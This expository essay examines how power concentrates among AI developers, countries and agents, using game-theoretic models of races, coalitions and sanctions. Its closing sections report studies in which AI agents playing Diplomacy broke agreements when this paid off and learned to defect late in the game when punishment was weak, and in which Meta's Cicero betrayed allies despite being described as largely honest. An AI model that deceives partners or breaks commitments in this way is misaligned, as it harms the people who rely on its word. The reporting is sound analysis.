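If leads compounded strongly, one developer would stay ahead and its lead would grow. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and tracks which model has the highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and 16 more models had taken the top place by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

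Counting models overstates how often the lead passed between companies. OpenAI held five of the six longest leads, including two in a row, when o1-mini led for 96 days and o1 for the next 98. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. In its June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, each with a margin of error of several points, so the two were practically tied. On 7 September 2026, the two companies' newer models were also tied on Artificial Analysis's index, with 53 points each, while Meta's best model had 48.

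Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI put their average lag at three months, or about 7 ECI points, in October 2025, and at four months, or 8 points, by May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent lags of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photos and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. These cover particular skills, so they can't be combined with the earlier figures into a trend. The rise from three months to four is only weak evidence that the gap is widening.

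No developer has had a runaway lead among released models. But a developer could keep its best model for its own research, and its real lead would then be longer than the one measured by test scores. Developers may also tune their models to public tests, which would make followers look closer than they are.

### When a research lead would widen

Cunningham and colleagues measure research progress by *algorithmic efficiency*, *A*, which doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the computing power. Higher efficiency may make new ideas harder or easier to find, and it also produces more capable AI, which can help with the research. They measure the combined effect with an elasticity, ε, the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If ε is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and chips.

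The same number decides whether a lead widens between two developers with equal staff and chips who can't copy each other. Efficiency then grows at a rate proportional to

$$A^{\,\varepsilon-1}.$$

If the leader is twice as efficient as the follower, then at ε = 0.8 it improves about 13% more slowly than the follower, so the lead shrinks. At ε = 1.2, it improves about 15% faster, so the lead grows.

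To judge which side of 1 the industry is on, Cunningham and colleagues started from estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. At those rates, research effort has had to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep up the pace. Doubling efficiency also adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For AI to supply the extra effort on its own, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

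The observed figure is below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the older model gave them no benefit, productivity rose by a compound 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

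Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure very likely too high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, noted that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and inferred that their total research output had more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree, and his inference depends on the code being as good and as concise as before. A doubling over 16 points would be about 4% per point.

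But an average over 15 months can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Anthropic's own figures also suggest that the loop is strengthening. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it without them. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate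 copy of Claude rated the level of automation.

So the company's model graded its own contribution. The measure also counts tasks rather than speed. A task that moves from "collaborates" to "leads" changes the headline figure even if it takes as long as before. If all tasks took equally long and the 26% that Claude led took no time, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Capabilities have grown faster, but not in proportion to that jump. In Epoch AI's data, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose 6.5 points between May and November 2025, and 11.4 points between November 2025 and June 2026. The daily gain was about 65% larger in the second period, though the margins of error are wide and Anthropic presumably also had more chips and staff by then. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

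A strong loop may also run for only a short time. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power needed for that step, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this brief acceleration a growth spurt. Human and AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. If chips are the bottleneck, a developer with a large lead in automated researchers gains little from that lead until it can buy more chips.

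Followers can use AI research tools too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Followers rarely get a rival's code and data, but the same skill should still make it easier to copy a rival's work.

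### A race in which safety costs speed

Short leads may be good for the balance of power but bad for safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the safety risk. Each of *n* teams has a skill level *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, so *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

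Suppose everybody knows everybody's skill, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it with a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is worth *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team stays behind only if *es* is no more than Δ, so the safest level at which the leader can still win is

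$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

So the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. If teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own, they all choose μ/(*ne*), or 1 if that is smaller. If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), again capped at 1. The table gives the chance of a disaster when *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

| Teams | Teams know nobody's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Teams know everybody's skill |
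|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

More teams make a disaster more likely here because the top two tend to be closer in skill. Knowing rivals' skill also makes it more likely, because a leader that sees its lead is small has to cut safety accordingly. But if teams barely mind losing and each knows only its own skill, adding a team can slightly reduce the risk, because the best of a larger group is likely to be more skilled and so can be more cautious.

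For AI developers, the model implies that a lead of a few weeks leaves little room for caution, and that public rankings add to the pressure. A compounding lead would give the leader more room. But if the winner kept everything, losing would also be worse, which corresponds to a higher *e*. The model covers a single race between teams whose skill never changes, so it can't show which effect is larger. There is also no good real-world measure of *s*. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, Anthropic reported that about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety work in one week of July 2026, but nobody knows what that share would be if its rivals were a year behind.

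### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country could also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else, without racing to build one decisive system. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how this might happen after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can automate both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

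In his illustration, an economy with starting output *Y*₀ follows

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where *k* is a constant. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Two countries that start with 60 and 40 units, and neither trade nor copy each other, then develop as follows.

| Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|
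| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 960 | 107 | 90% |
| 11,760 | 119 | 99% |

The larger country reaches 99% of the two countries' combined output after its own output has doubled between seven and eight times. By then, the smaller country's output has slightly less than tripled. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it must stop holding at some point, and the final split depends on when that happens.

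If other countries can form a trading bloc, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter, so a bloc of all other countries would outgrow it. Forethought considers it plausible that a country that leads in AI could pass half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

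No country can make everything it needs. The semiconductor supply chain crosses many borders, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover how to build chipmaking machines. But if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, their shares of world output would stay the same, and the largest economy would still be on course to increase its lead. At very high growth rates, the loss might last only weeks. The largest economy could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

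Forethought takes the spread of technology more seriously as an objection. Followers can copy what a leader had to discover. OpenAI made systems similar to its o1 model easier to build just by announcing it, and anyone who can buy a robot can take it apart to see how it works. AI labour is also most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI might tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort of this kind, most likely by a bloc that extends today's export controls on chips.

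The months-long lag of open-weight models gives the objection limited support, because their developers could learn from published research and from products that companies wanted to sell. A government trying to dominate would restrict both.

Members of a winning bloc would also have to worry about being left behind in turn. If 51 of a hundred equal parties outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Parties that foresaw this might refuse to join. A shared ideology or binding commitments might reassure them. A single country has less of this problem because its government can stop half its economy from breaking away.

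Unclaimed resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country had 90% of world output for a while and used that time to claim 90% of the solar system's energy, its rivals couldn't catch up later just by learning the same technology.

The argument is weaker for a single company, though Forethought still finds it "strikingly plausible". The company would need to gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI and then build more physical capital than everyone else before losing it. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled its capital every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. It would have only about $1.7 trillion if doubling took a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AGI. He later decided that faster doubling was more likely, because the company's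 AI would by then be well beyond AGI.

Davidson deliberately left the use of force out of this analysis. Governments would have strong security reasons to stop a company from acquiring that much industry. Other states might also act before they are outgrown. The smaller country in the table expects its share to fall from 40% to 1%. If military strength followed output, that country would, like Powell's declining state, have a reason to attack early, although the lasting damage from a nuclear war would be a reason to settle instead.

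## Coalitions against the strongest agent

A country that expects others to outgrow it can look for allies before it considers an attack. Suppose one agent has 30% of all resources and seven others have 10% each. At a decisiveness of 2, each of the seven would win 10% of its fights against the leader alone, but together they would win about 84%.

Even so, weaker agents often fail to combine, as the many historical state systems that ended in hegemony suggest. One obstacle is *free-riding*. Agents that resist suffer losses, but if they succeed, agents that took no part benefit as well, so each is tempted to leave resistance to others. The other is that an agent that resists alone will probably lose, so each will resist only if it expects others to.

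### A ruler and two groups of citizens

Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) models the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler decides whether to violate the rights of two groups, which then decide at the same time whether to accept the ruler's decision or challenge it. The ruler can stay in power with the support of just one group, so a challenge succeeds only if both take part.

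Suppose each group has 8 units, the ruler takes 3 from each, and a challenge costs a group 1 whether or not it succeeds. If both challenge, the ruler falls and each group gets its 3 units back. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B accepts | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 5, 5 | 5, 4 |
| **A challenges** | 4, 5 | 7, 7 |

Both groups are better off if they challenge together, but neither wants to do so alone. If A thinks that B will challenge with probability *p*, a challenge is worth it for A when

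$$7p + 4(1-p) \ge 5, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The same citizens, with the same grievances, may tolerate a ruler for decades or overthrow him, depending on what they expect each other to do.

The ruler can make coordination harder by treating the groups differently. Suppose he takes 3 from A and gives 1 of it to B, which then has 9. If B joined A's challenge, it would have only 7, so B has a reason to help only if it is worried about later rounds. If refusing means A never helps B, and the ruler then takes 3 from both groups in every later round, B gets 9 now and 5 per round afterwards. If B helps and the next ruler respects both groups' rights, B gets 7 now and 8 per round afterwards. Helping is better when the discount factor is at least 0.4. Patience therefore makes this coalition easier to form, although it made rivals more likely to fight in McBride and Skaperdas's model.

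Weingast thought that citizens would struggle to resolve such differences between groups without central direction. He concluded that democracy is stable only if officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits, as they would if they expected citizens to challenge them together.

With only two groups, neither can free-ride, because the challenge fails unless both take part. Suppose there is a third group that has also lost 3 units, and any two can bring the ruler down. If two of them challenge, the third gets 8 by staying at home and 7 by joining in. A larger opposition can succeed without some of its members, which gives each member less reason to take part.

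### What allies do after they win

Allies that overcome both obstacles can still turn on each other. In Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's model (*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, 2008), any group with more than half of the total strength can eliminate everyone else. The same rule then applies among the survivors, who cannot make binding promises not to eliminate each other.

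Suppose three agents have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them can remove the third.

| Coalition | First agent removed | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 4 removes 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 | 5 removes 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 5 removes 4 |

Whichever two agents joined to attack the third, the weaker partner would be eliminated next. If it foresees this, it refuses to join, so no attack begins and all three survive. If the agents don't look ahead, the first attack succeeds and eventually only one agent survives.

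If the strongest agent had a strength of 8 instead of 5, it would be stronger than the other two combined and could remove them both, even if they cooperated. This becomes possible once its strength exceeds 7, their combined strength. Below 7, the strongest agent is safe only because the other two can't trust each other.

A fourth agent can change the result. Suppose an agent with a strength of 10 joins the original three. Those three have a combined strength of 12, and removing the newcomer returns them to the stable situation of 3, 4 and 5. They can therefore attack it safely, even though it is at least twice as strong as each of them. The newcomer can't save itself by finding allies, because it would be stronger than any two partners combined and could remove them afterwards.

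A coalition against a leader is thus more credible if its members would keep each other in check after winning. With strengths of 4, 4 and 5, the two equal agents could safely remove the strongest, since neither would then have more than half of the remaining strength. Unequal partners might also reach a balance if they could take over the leader's strength and divide it between them. With strengths of 3, 4 and 5, the weaker partner would take three of the leader's units and the stronger would take two, leaving each with 6. But both would have to receive their shares at the same time, or whichever received its share first could attack the other.

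### The deadline for resistance

These strengths don't change over time. If the leader is growing faster than the others, a coalition that could win today may be too weak later. Take a leader with 30% of all resources that grows by 12% a round while everyone else grows by 10%. It outweighs all the others combined after

$$n = \frac{\ln(70/30)}{\ln(1.12/1.10)} \approx 47 \text{ rounds.}$$

That is the deadline if every rival joins. Suppose there are ten equal rivals, the stronger side always wins, and each rival independently joins with 80% probability. The last column gives the chance that a particular rival's choice decides the outcome.

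| Rounds | Rivals needed | Chance that enough join | Chance that one rival's choice decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 5 | 99% | 2% |
| 9–18 | 6 | 97% | 7% |
| 19–27 | 7 | 88% | 18% |
| 28–34 | 8 | 68% | 30% |
| 35–41 | 9 | 38% | 30% |
| 42–47 | 10 | 11% | 13% |
| 48 onwards | More than 10 | 0% | 0% |

Resistance is more likely to fail than succeed from round 35, well before the deadline. The main obstacle also changes over time. Early on, five rivals are enough, so each can expect the others to succeed without it. Near the end, resistance needs every rival, so nobody can free-ride, but each has reason to doubt that all the others will join.

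If each rival gains 10 when the leader is stopped and loses 2 by joining, a selfish rival joins only when its choice has at least a 20% chance of deciding the outcome. In the table, the chance is that high only from round 28 to round 41. If all ten rivals reasoned this way, they wouldn't each be 80% likely to join in the earlier rounds, when success would be easiest.

The deadline is less sharp if the weaker side can sometimes win. At a decisiveness of 2, all ten rivals together would have an 84% chance of winning at the start, about 50% at round 47 and 30% at round 71. Their chance would never reach zero, but waiting would still lower it.

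The rivals may not know how fast the leader is growing. The deadline is about 94 rounds away if its growth rate is 11%, but only 19 if the rate is 15%. A single agent controlling all ten rivals would have good reason to act before the earliest plausible deadline, but ten separate agents are more likely to delay. Those that expect a late deadline see no need to sacrifice anything yet, and those that expect an early one can't win by themselves. Even a rival that has worked out the deadline correctly needs enough of the others to believe it.

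Waiting also gives agents information, so cautious ones have a good reason to delay. After ten rounds, the leader would have about 32% of all resources if it grew by 11% a round and 40% if it grew by 15%, so its rivals could easily tell the two rates apart. But in the second case, they would have used more than half the time they had to act, so the leader benefits from hiding its growth for as long as it can.

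The problem would remain even if everyone knew the deadline was round 47, because each would be tempted to wait until shortly before it, when success requires all ten.

### Foragers who restrain would-be leaders

Some small societies seem to have overcome these obstacles. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, 1993) argued that followers in egalitarian societies create equality deliberately by dominating their leaders, an arrangement Boehm called a *reverse dominance hierarchy*. Anthropologists had often explained equality among foragers by their circumstances, for instance that nomads can't accumulate much wealth. Boehm pointed out that many egalitarian peoples are neither foragers nor nomads, but that they all live in fairly small groups and disapprove of hierarchy, especially bossy leaders.

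These groups' mildest response to an overbearing leader may be to stop following him, but Boehm also lists killings. A !Kung community in southern Africa may execute extremely aggressive men. In parts of Arnhem Land, Aboriginal Australians traditionally killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. In South America, a Yaruro "chief" was killed for making his own deals with outsiders.

Unlike many strong leaders, the leaders of these groups had no bodyguards or loyal police, and Boehm notes that a whole community can easily kill a leader without such protection. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, one person could do so by stealth at little risk, so no coalition was needed. The Iliaura of Australia handed a quarrelsome man, reputedly strong in magic, to a vengeance party from another group. Where clans feud, a killing can lead to retaliation unless the man's own clan carries it out. These cases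 are evidence that groups can restrain a dominant individual when resistance takes little effort or risk, but they don't show how often groups tried and failed.

In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) found that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven areas, including leadership, gender, social connections and access to land. They attribute the equality that does exist to several processes. People cut down each other's status, but they also demand shares of what others have, pool risks, make decisions by consensus, and can move away. Moving away is particularly different from Boehm's mechanism because a person can leave a bully without anyone else's help.

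Boehm's argument about the distant past is less well supported than his examples. *Whither dominance?* objects that behaviour leaves only indirect traces, and cites work suggesting that early human societies were very diverse. *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’* proposes that hunter-gatherers in the last Ice Age deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality with the seasons. If so, people may have been good at ending dominance but not committed to preventing it.

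According to *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality*, graves and houses show little sign of institutionalised inequality until about 11,000 years ago, though some archaeologists contest this. Markedly unequal societies replaced nearly all others only in the past few thousand years. Whatever kept leaders weak in small groups evidently didn't stop this replacement.

### How alliances can produce equality

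*Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) simulates how alliances might arise among individuals who can't work out complicated strategies. Pairs of individuals repeatedly fight over status or resources. Everyone else has a 50% chance of noticing a fight, and those who notice may help one side. They decide based on their *affinity* for each fighter, a number that starts at zero and changes with experience.

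At zero affinity, the chance of helping is 5%. After each fight, affinity rises by 1 between individuals on the winning side and by 0.5 between those on the losing side, while affinity between opponents falls by 0.5. All affinities fade towards zero at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time. Each individual's fighting strength is a random number between 0 and 10.

A coalition's size matters a great deal in these fights because its strength is its members' average strength multiplied by the square of their number. Its chance of winning is its share of the two sides' total strength. Two individuals with a strength of 3 each therefore have a combined strength of 12, which gives them a 55% chance against one with a strength of 10. If their strengths were added instead, they would have a combined strength of 6 and a 38% chance.

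A small change in some settings could cause a sudden shift from no alliances to at least one very strong one. Larger groups, greater awareness of fights, more readiness to help and longer memories all made alliances more likely. Members of a strong alliance had similar success regardless of their own fighting ability, but success could still differ greatly between alliances in the same group.

To produce equality across the group, Gavrilets and colleagues added births and deaths to their model and let newcomers inherit the friendships and hostilities of a parent or role model. A few alliances coexisted when inheritance was weak. When it was strong, larger alliances won more fights, and their members attracted or produced more newcomers, who joined the same alliance. A single alliance could then absorb the entire group within several generations. The compounding advantage of alliance size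 thus left individuals of very different strength nearly equal.

*The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* reports a similarly sudden transition in another model. It criticises the earlier simulation for not explicitly connecting affinities to language, which may have helped early humans organise.

The simulation leaves out both obstacles in Weingast's problem, because individuals don't weigh the cost of joining or consider whether their side is likely to win. It therefore shows that alliances could produce equality if people help their friends by habit, but not that calculating agents would do the same. Gavrilets and colleagues advise caution in applying their model to contemporary humans, who do consider costs and risks.

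The rule for combined strength also favours the opposition. Under that rule, seven agents with 10% of resources each would have a combined strength of 490, against 30 for a leader with 30%. If the leader grew by 12% a round and the others by 10%, the leader would take about 155 rounds to outweigh them, instead of the 47 it would take if strengths were simply added. Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that hierarchy returned with the first civilisations because control of weapons, information and food came to matter more in conflicts than the number of people on each side. An AI developer with a large lead in computing power may be closer to that situation than to a fight between foragers.

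### AI agents facing a stronger player

There is little direct evidence on whether AI agents combine against a leader. The peasants in Borah's simulation could not form a coalition against their king. In O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game, players could form alliances, but they saw only the territories they held or bordered, so they could easily miss that a rival was about to win. None of the published measures of behaviour tracks whether players allied against the leader.

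Players negotiated only in pairs, so three weaker players would have to use separate conversations to agree to resist the strongest player together. AI agents negotiated with an average of 1.60 different opponents per game, compared with 1.94 for people, so many agents didn't talk to both of the partners they would have needed.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) includes case studies in which weaker agents give in to stronger ones. The agents are language models playing Diplomacy, a board game in which countries negotiate and then move their armies. In one case, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew its armies. Italy, played by the smaller model Devstral-Small, complied fully, and France invaded anyway. In another, Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, submitted to similar demands from OpenAI's o3, playing Russia, and Russia later eliminated Turkey. Each concession left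 the weaker player with less to offer an ally later. Two selected cases can't show how common this is, but they do show the danger of dealing with a stronger agent alone.

One uncooperative agent can also unite the others. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of the field, describes work in which one agent's greedy or hostile behaviour in a negotiation pushed the group towards compromise or coalition. A compromise may reward the greedy agent, while a coalition could restrain it.

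Earlier agents, which learned only by trial and error, had trouble forming alliances. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) found that standard learning methods, though very successful in two-player games of pure conflict, failed to produce alliances when there were more players. Agents that could sign contracts did better in a simple model of economic competition. That fits the theory, because an enforceable contract can remove both the temptation to free-ride and the fear of betrayal.

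### When the coalition becomes the next leader

A victorious coalition may take the leader's place. In the simulation by Gavrilets and colleagues, the dominant alliance sometimes lasted only while any agent remained outside it, because fights against outsiders strengthened the bonds between members. Once the alliance included everyone, members could fight only each other, and it quickly broke up. Smaller alliances then formed and the cycle began again.

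In the runs the researchers illustrate, this happened when newcomers fully inherited their role model's or parent's relationships and affinities faded at the usual rate of 0.05. At half that rate, equality lasted. The researchers' analysis also implies that group-wide equality can't last if fights reduce affinity on average. Under the standard settings, the average of the four possible changes in affinity is slightly positive, but it would be negative if allies' affinity fell by 0.5 after a defeat instead of rising by 0.5.

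A different danger for coalitions of calculating agents is that one member may dominate the others once the strongest agent is gone. Suppose agents with strengths of 3, 4 and 8 could together remove one with a strength of 10. The agent with strength 8 would then be stronger than the other two combined, so they would gain nothing from helping it. A coalition of 3, 4 and 5 is safer, but only while its members grow at similar rates. If the agent with strength 5 grew by 12% a round and its partners by 10%, it would be stronger than the two combined after 19 rounds.

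A would-be leader also has to convince supporters that he will reward them after he wins. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers leaders' temptation to withhold what they owe past supporters a central problem in politics. In his model, a leader who answers to nobody can credibly recruit only limited support. He can recruit more by organising his supporters into a court that could bring him down, because they then have a reason to believe his promises. But the court can restrain him only while its members are strong enough to bring him down. In the example with different growth rates, the 3 and the 4 could hold the 5 to its promises for 18 rounds.

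## Norms, sanctions and elected enforcers

A *sanction* is a penalty that agents impose on another agent for breaking a norm or rule. The court in Myerson's model can impose an extreme sanction by removing a leader. Milder sanctions, such as fines, may deter an agent long before it is strong enough to dominate.

Suppose an agent gains *g* by breaking a norm, for instance by seizing resources that others hold. If the others punish it with probability *q*, and the punishment costs it *L*, a selfish agent obeys the norm when

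$$qL > g.$$

To deter a violation, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain. If an agent gains 10 from a violation and others punish half of all violations, the penalty must be more than 20. Making violators return what they took isn't enough, because they keep it the other half of the time.

Seizing power can pay for a long time afterwards, which raises the penalty needed. If the seized resources also bring in *h* in every later round, the condition becomes

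$$qL > g + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,h.$$

With *h* = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the later income is worth 9. The total gain is then 19, and the penalty must exceed 38. A single fine must therefore be larger for a patient agent. A patient agent also loses more from a lasting sanction, such as exclusion from later cooperation.

### Punishment among equals

Somebody has to punish people who break a norm, and the punisher usually has to give something up. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) tested whether people would pay to punish others when they had nothing to gain from it. The experiment put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every group member. If all four contributed everything, they earned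 32 tokens each. A student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything earned 44, or 12 more.

The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could also assign each other penalty points. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. If the other three students each spent one token to assign one point to the student with 44 tokens, that student would lose 13.2 tokens, slightly more than the gain from free-riding.

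Selfish students wouldn't have paid even that, because everyone knew which round was the last. If all the students had been selfish and known this about each other, they would have contributed nothing. The table gives their actual average contributions, out of 20.

| Groups and rounds | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
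| New group every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Punishment quickly raised contributions. In the fixed groups, students who had given less than the maximum and received penalty points raised their contributions in the next round in 89% of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens. Anger may explain why people paid to punish others. In a 1999 draft of the paper, Fehr and Gächter reported that free-riding provoked strong negative emotions in cooperators, which were stronger the further a free-rider fell below the group's standard.

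Punishing was expensive at first, so the fixed groups did not earn more with it than without it until the fourth round. By the last round, they earned about 20% more with it. The changing groups earned more with it only in the last two rounds.

The experiment is good evidence that equals can enforce a norm without a leader. But every student started each round with the same 20 tokens, so nobody could grow too strong to punish. The students also never learned who had punished them, so they could not target retaliation at their punishers.

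### When the target is stronger

A powerful agent can resist a sanction. Suppose a penalty of 20 takes effect only if the punishers beat the target in a contest with a decisiveness of 2. The table shows the expected penalty.

| Target's share of all resources | Everyone else punishes together | One agent with 10% punishes alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.8 | 10 |
| 30% | 16.9 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.8 |
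| 60% | 6.2 | 0.5 |

If the target gains 10 units by breaking the norm, the whole group can deter it only while the target holds less than half of the resources. An agent acting alone can't reliably deter even an equal, and it also risks retaliation. If a defeated punisher loses 5 units, an agent punishing alone loses an average of 2.5 units against an equal and 4.5 against a target with 30% of the resources.

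Exclusion avoids a fight, because the others only have to stop cooperating. In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues worked out when this threat is strong enough. In their main example, player *i* receives *e*ᵢ tokens in every round and can contribute them to a pool. The pool multiplies each player's contribution by that player's productivity, *r*ᵢ, and the *n* players share the result equally. They can sustain full contributions only if every player with any tokens satisfies

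$$\frac{\delta}{n}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j e_j \ge \left(1-\frac{r_i}{n}\right)e_i.$$

The left side is what player *i* would lose if the others stopped contributing from the next round on, and the right side is what player *i* gains by keeping its own tokens now. A player with a larger share of the tokens gains more by keeping them and would lose less if the others stopped contributing, because the others have fewer tokens to contribute.

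If all *n* players have the same productivity *r*, full cooperation gives each of them *r*/*n* of the group's total tokens. A player that already holds more than this would be better off alone, so exclusion can't deter it, however patient it is. At a productivity of 1.6, this threshold is 80% of the tokens for two players and 32% for five.

Hauser and colleagues tested the theory with 436 people recruited online. Pairs divided 100 tokens per round in a fixed proportion for at least 20 rounds. The third column of the table applies the condition above to each version of the game.

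| Tokens per round (first, second player) | Productivity (first, second player) | Lowest δ for full cooperation | Share of tokens contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% |
| 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% |
| 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% |
| 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% |
| 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | None | 45.5% |

In the last row, the richer player would get 72.5 tokens per round from full cooperation but could keep 75 by contributing nothing. Richer players in this version contributed 39.7% of their tokens, and their poorer partners contributed 62.9%. In about an eighth of the rounds, both players contributed exactly 25 tokens, which was all of the poorer player's tokens and a third of the richer player's.

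The fourth row shows that inequality doesn't always harm cooperation. When the richer player was also the more productive one, players contributed as much as they did with equal tokens, and the pair earned more.

The second row is harder to explain, because sufficiently patient players could in theory cooperate fully. However, they would have to use something like grim trigger, under which a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from mistakes, but Hauser and colleagues' condition for that strategy implies that it can't sustain cooperation in this game once one player has more than two thirds of the tokens.

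Winnings in these games didn't carry over between rounds either. Hauser and colleagues describe an experiment by Gächter and others in which each round's accumulated wealth became the next round's endowment, and inequality grew over time. In another experiment, by Reuben and Riedl, unequal groups kept contributions high when members could punish each other, but the norm they enforced depended on the kind of inequality. Unequal agents may therefore be able to enforce a norm but still disagree about which norm to enforce.

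### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

In 2022, János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind studied sanctions among AI agents that played Diplomacy (*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*). Their agents could agree to restrict their moves, but nothing forced them to comply. Agents that broke agreements did better than agents that always kept them. The researchers then introduced agents that responded to a broken agreement by trying to weaken the offender for the rest of the game. Their retaliation removed much of the advantage of breaking agreements.

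The researchers also let the offenders learn from playing against these punishers. The offenders learned to keep nearly all their agreements and to break one only when the gain was large and the other side could do little in return, typically late in the game. This is what the sanction condition predicts, because a punishment that lasts for the rest of the game does the offender less harm when little of the game remains.

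Sanctions restrain agents better than their developers' good intentions do. Meta's Cicero, another Diplomacy system from 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary language, and its developers described it as largely honest. *AI Deception* (2023) examined transcripts of its games and found that it broke deals and betrayed allies when the alliances no longer helped it win.

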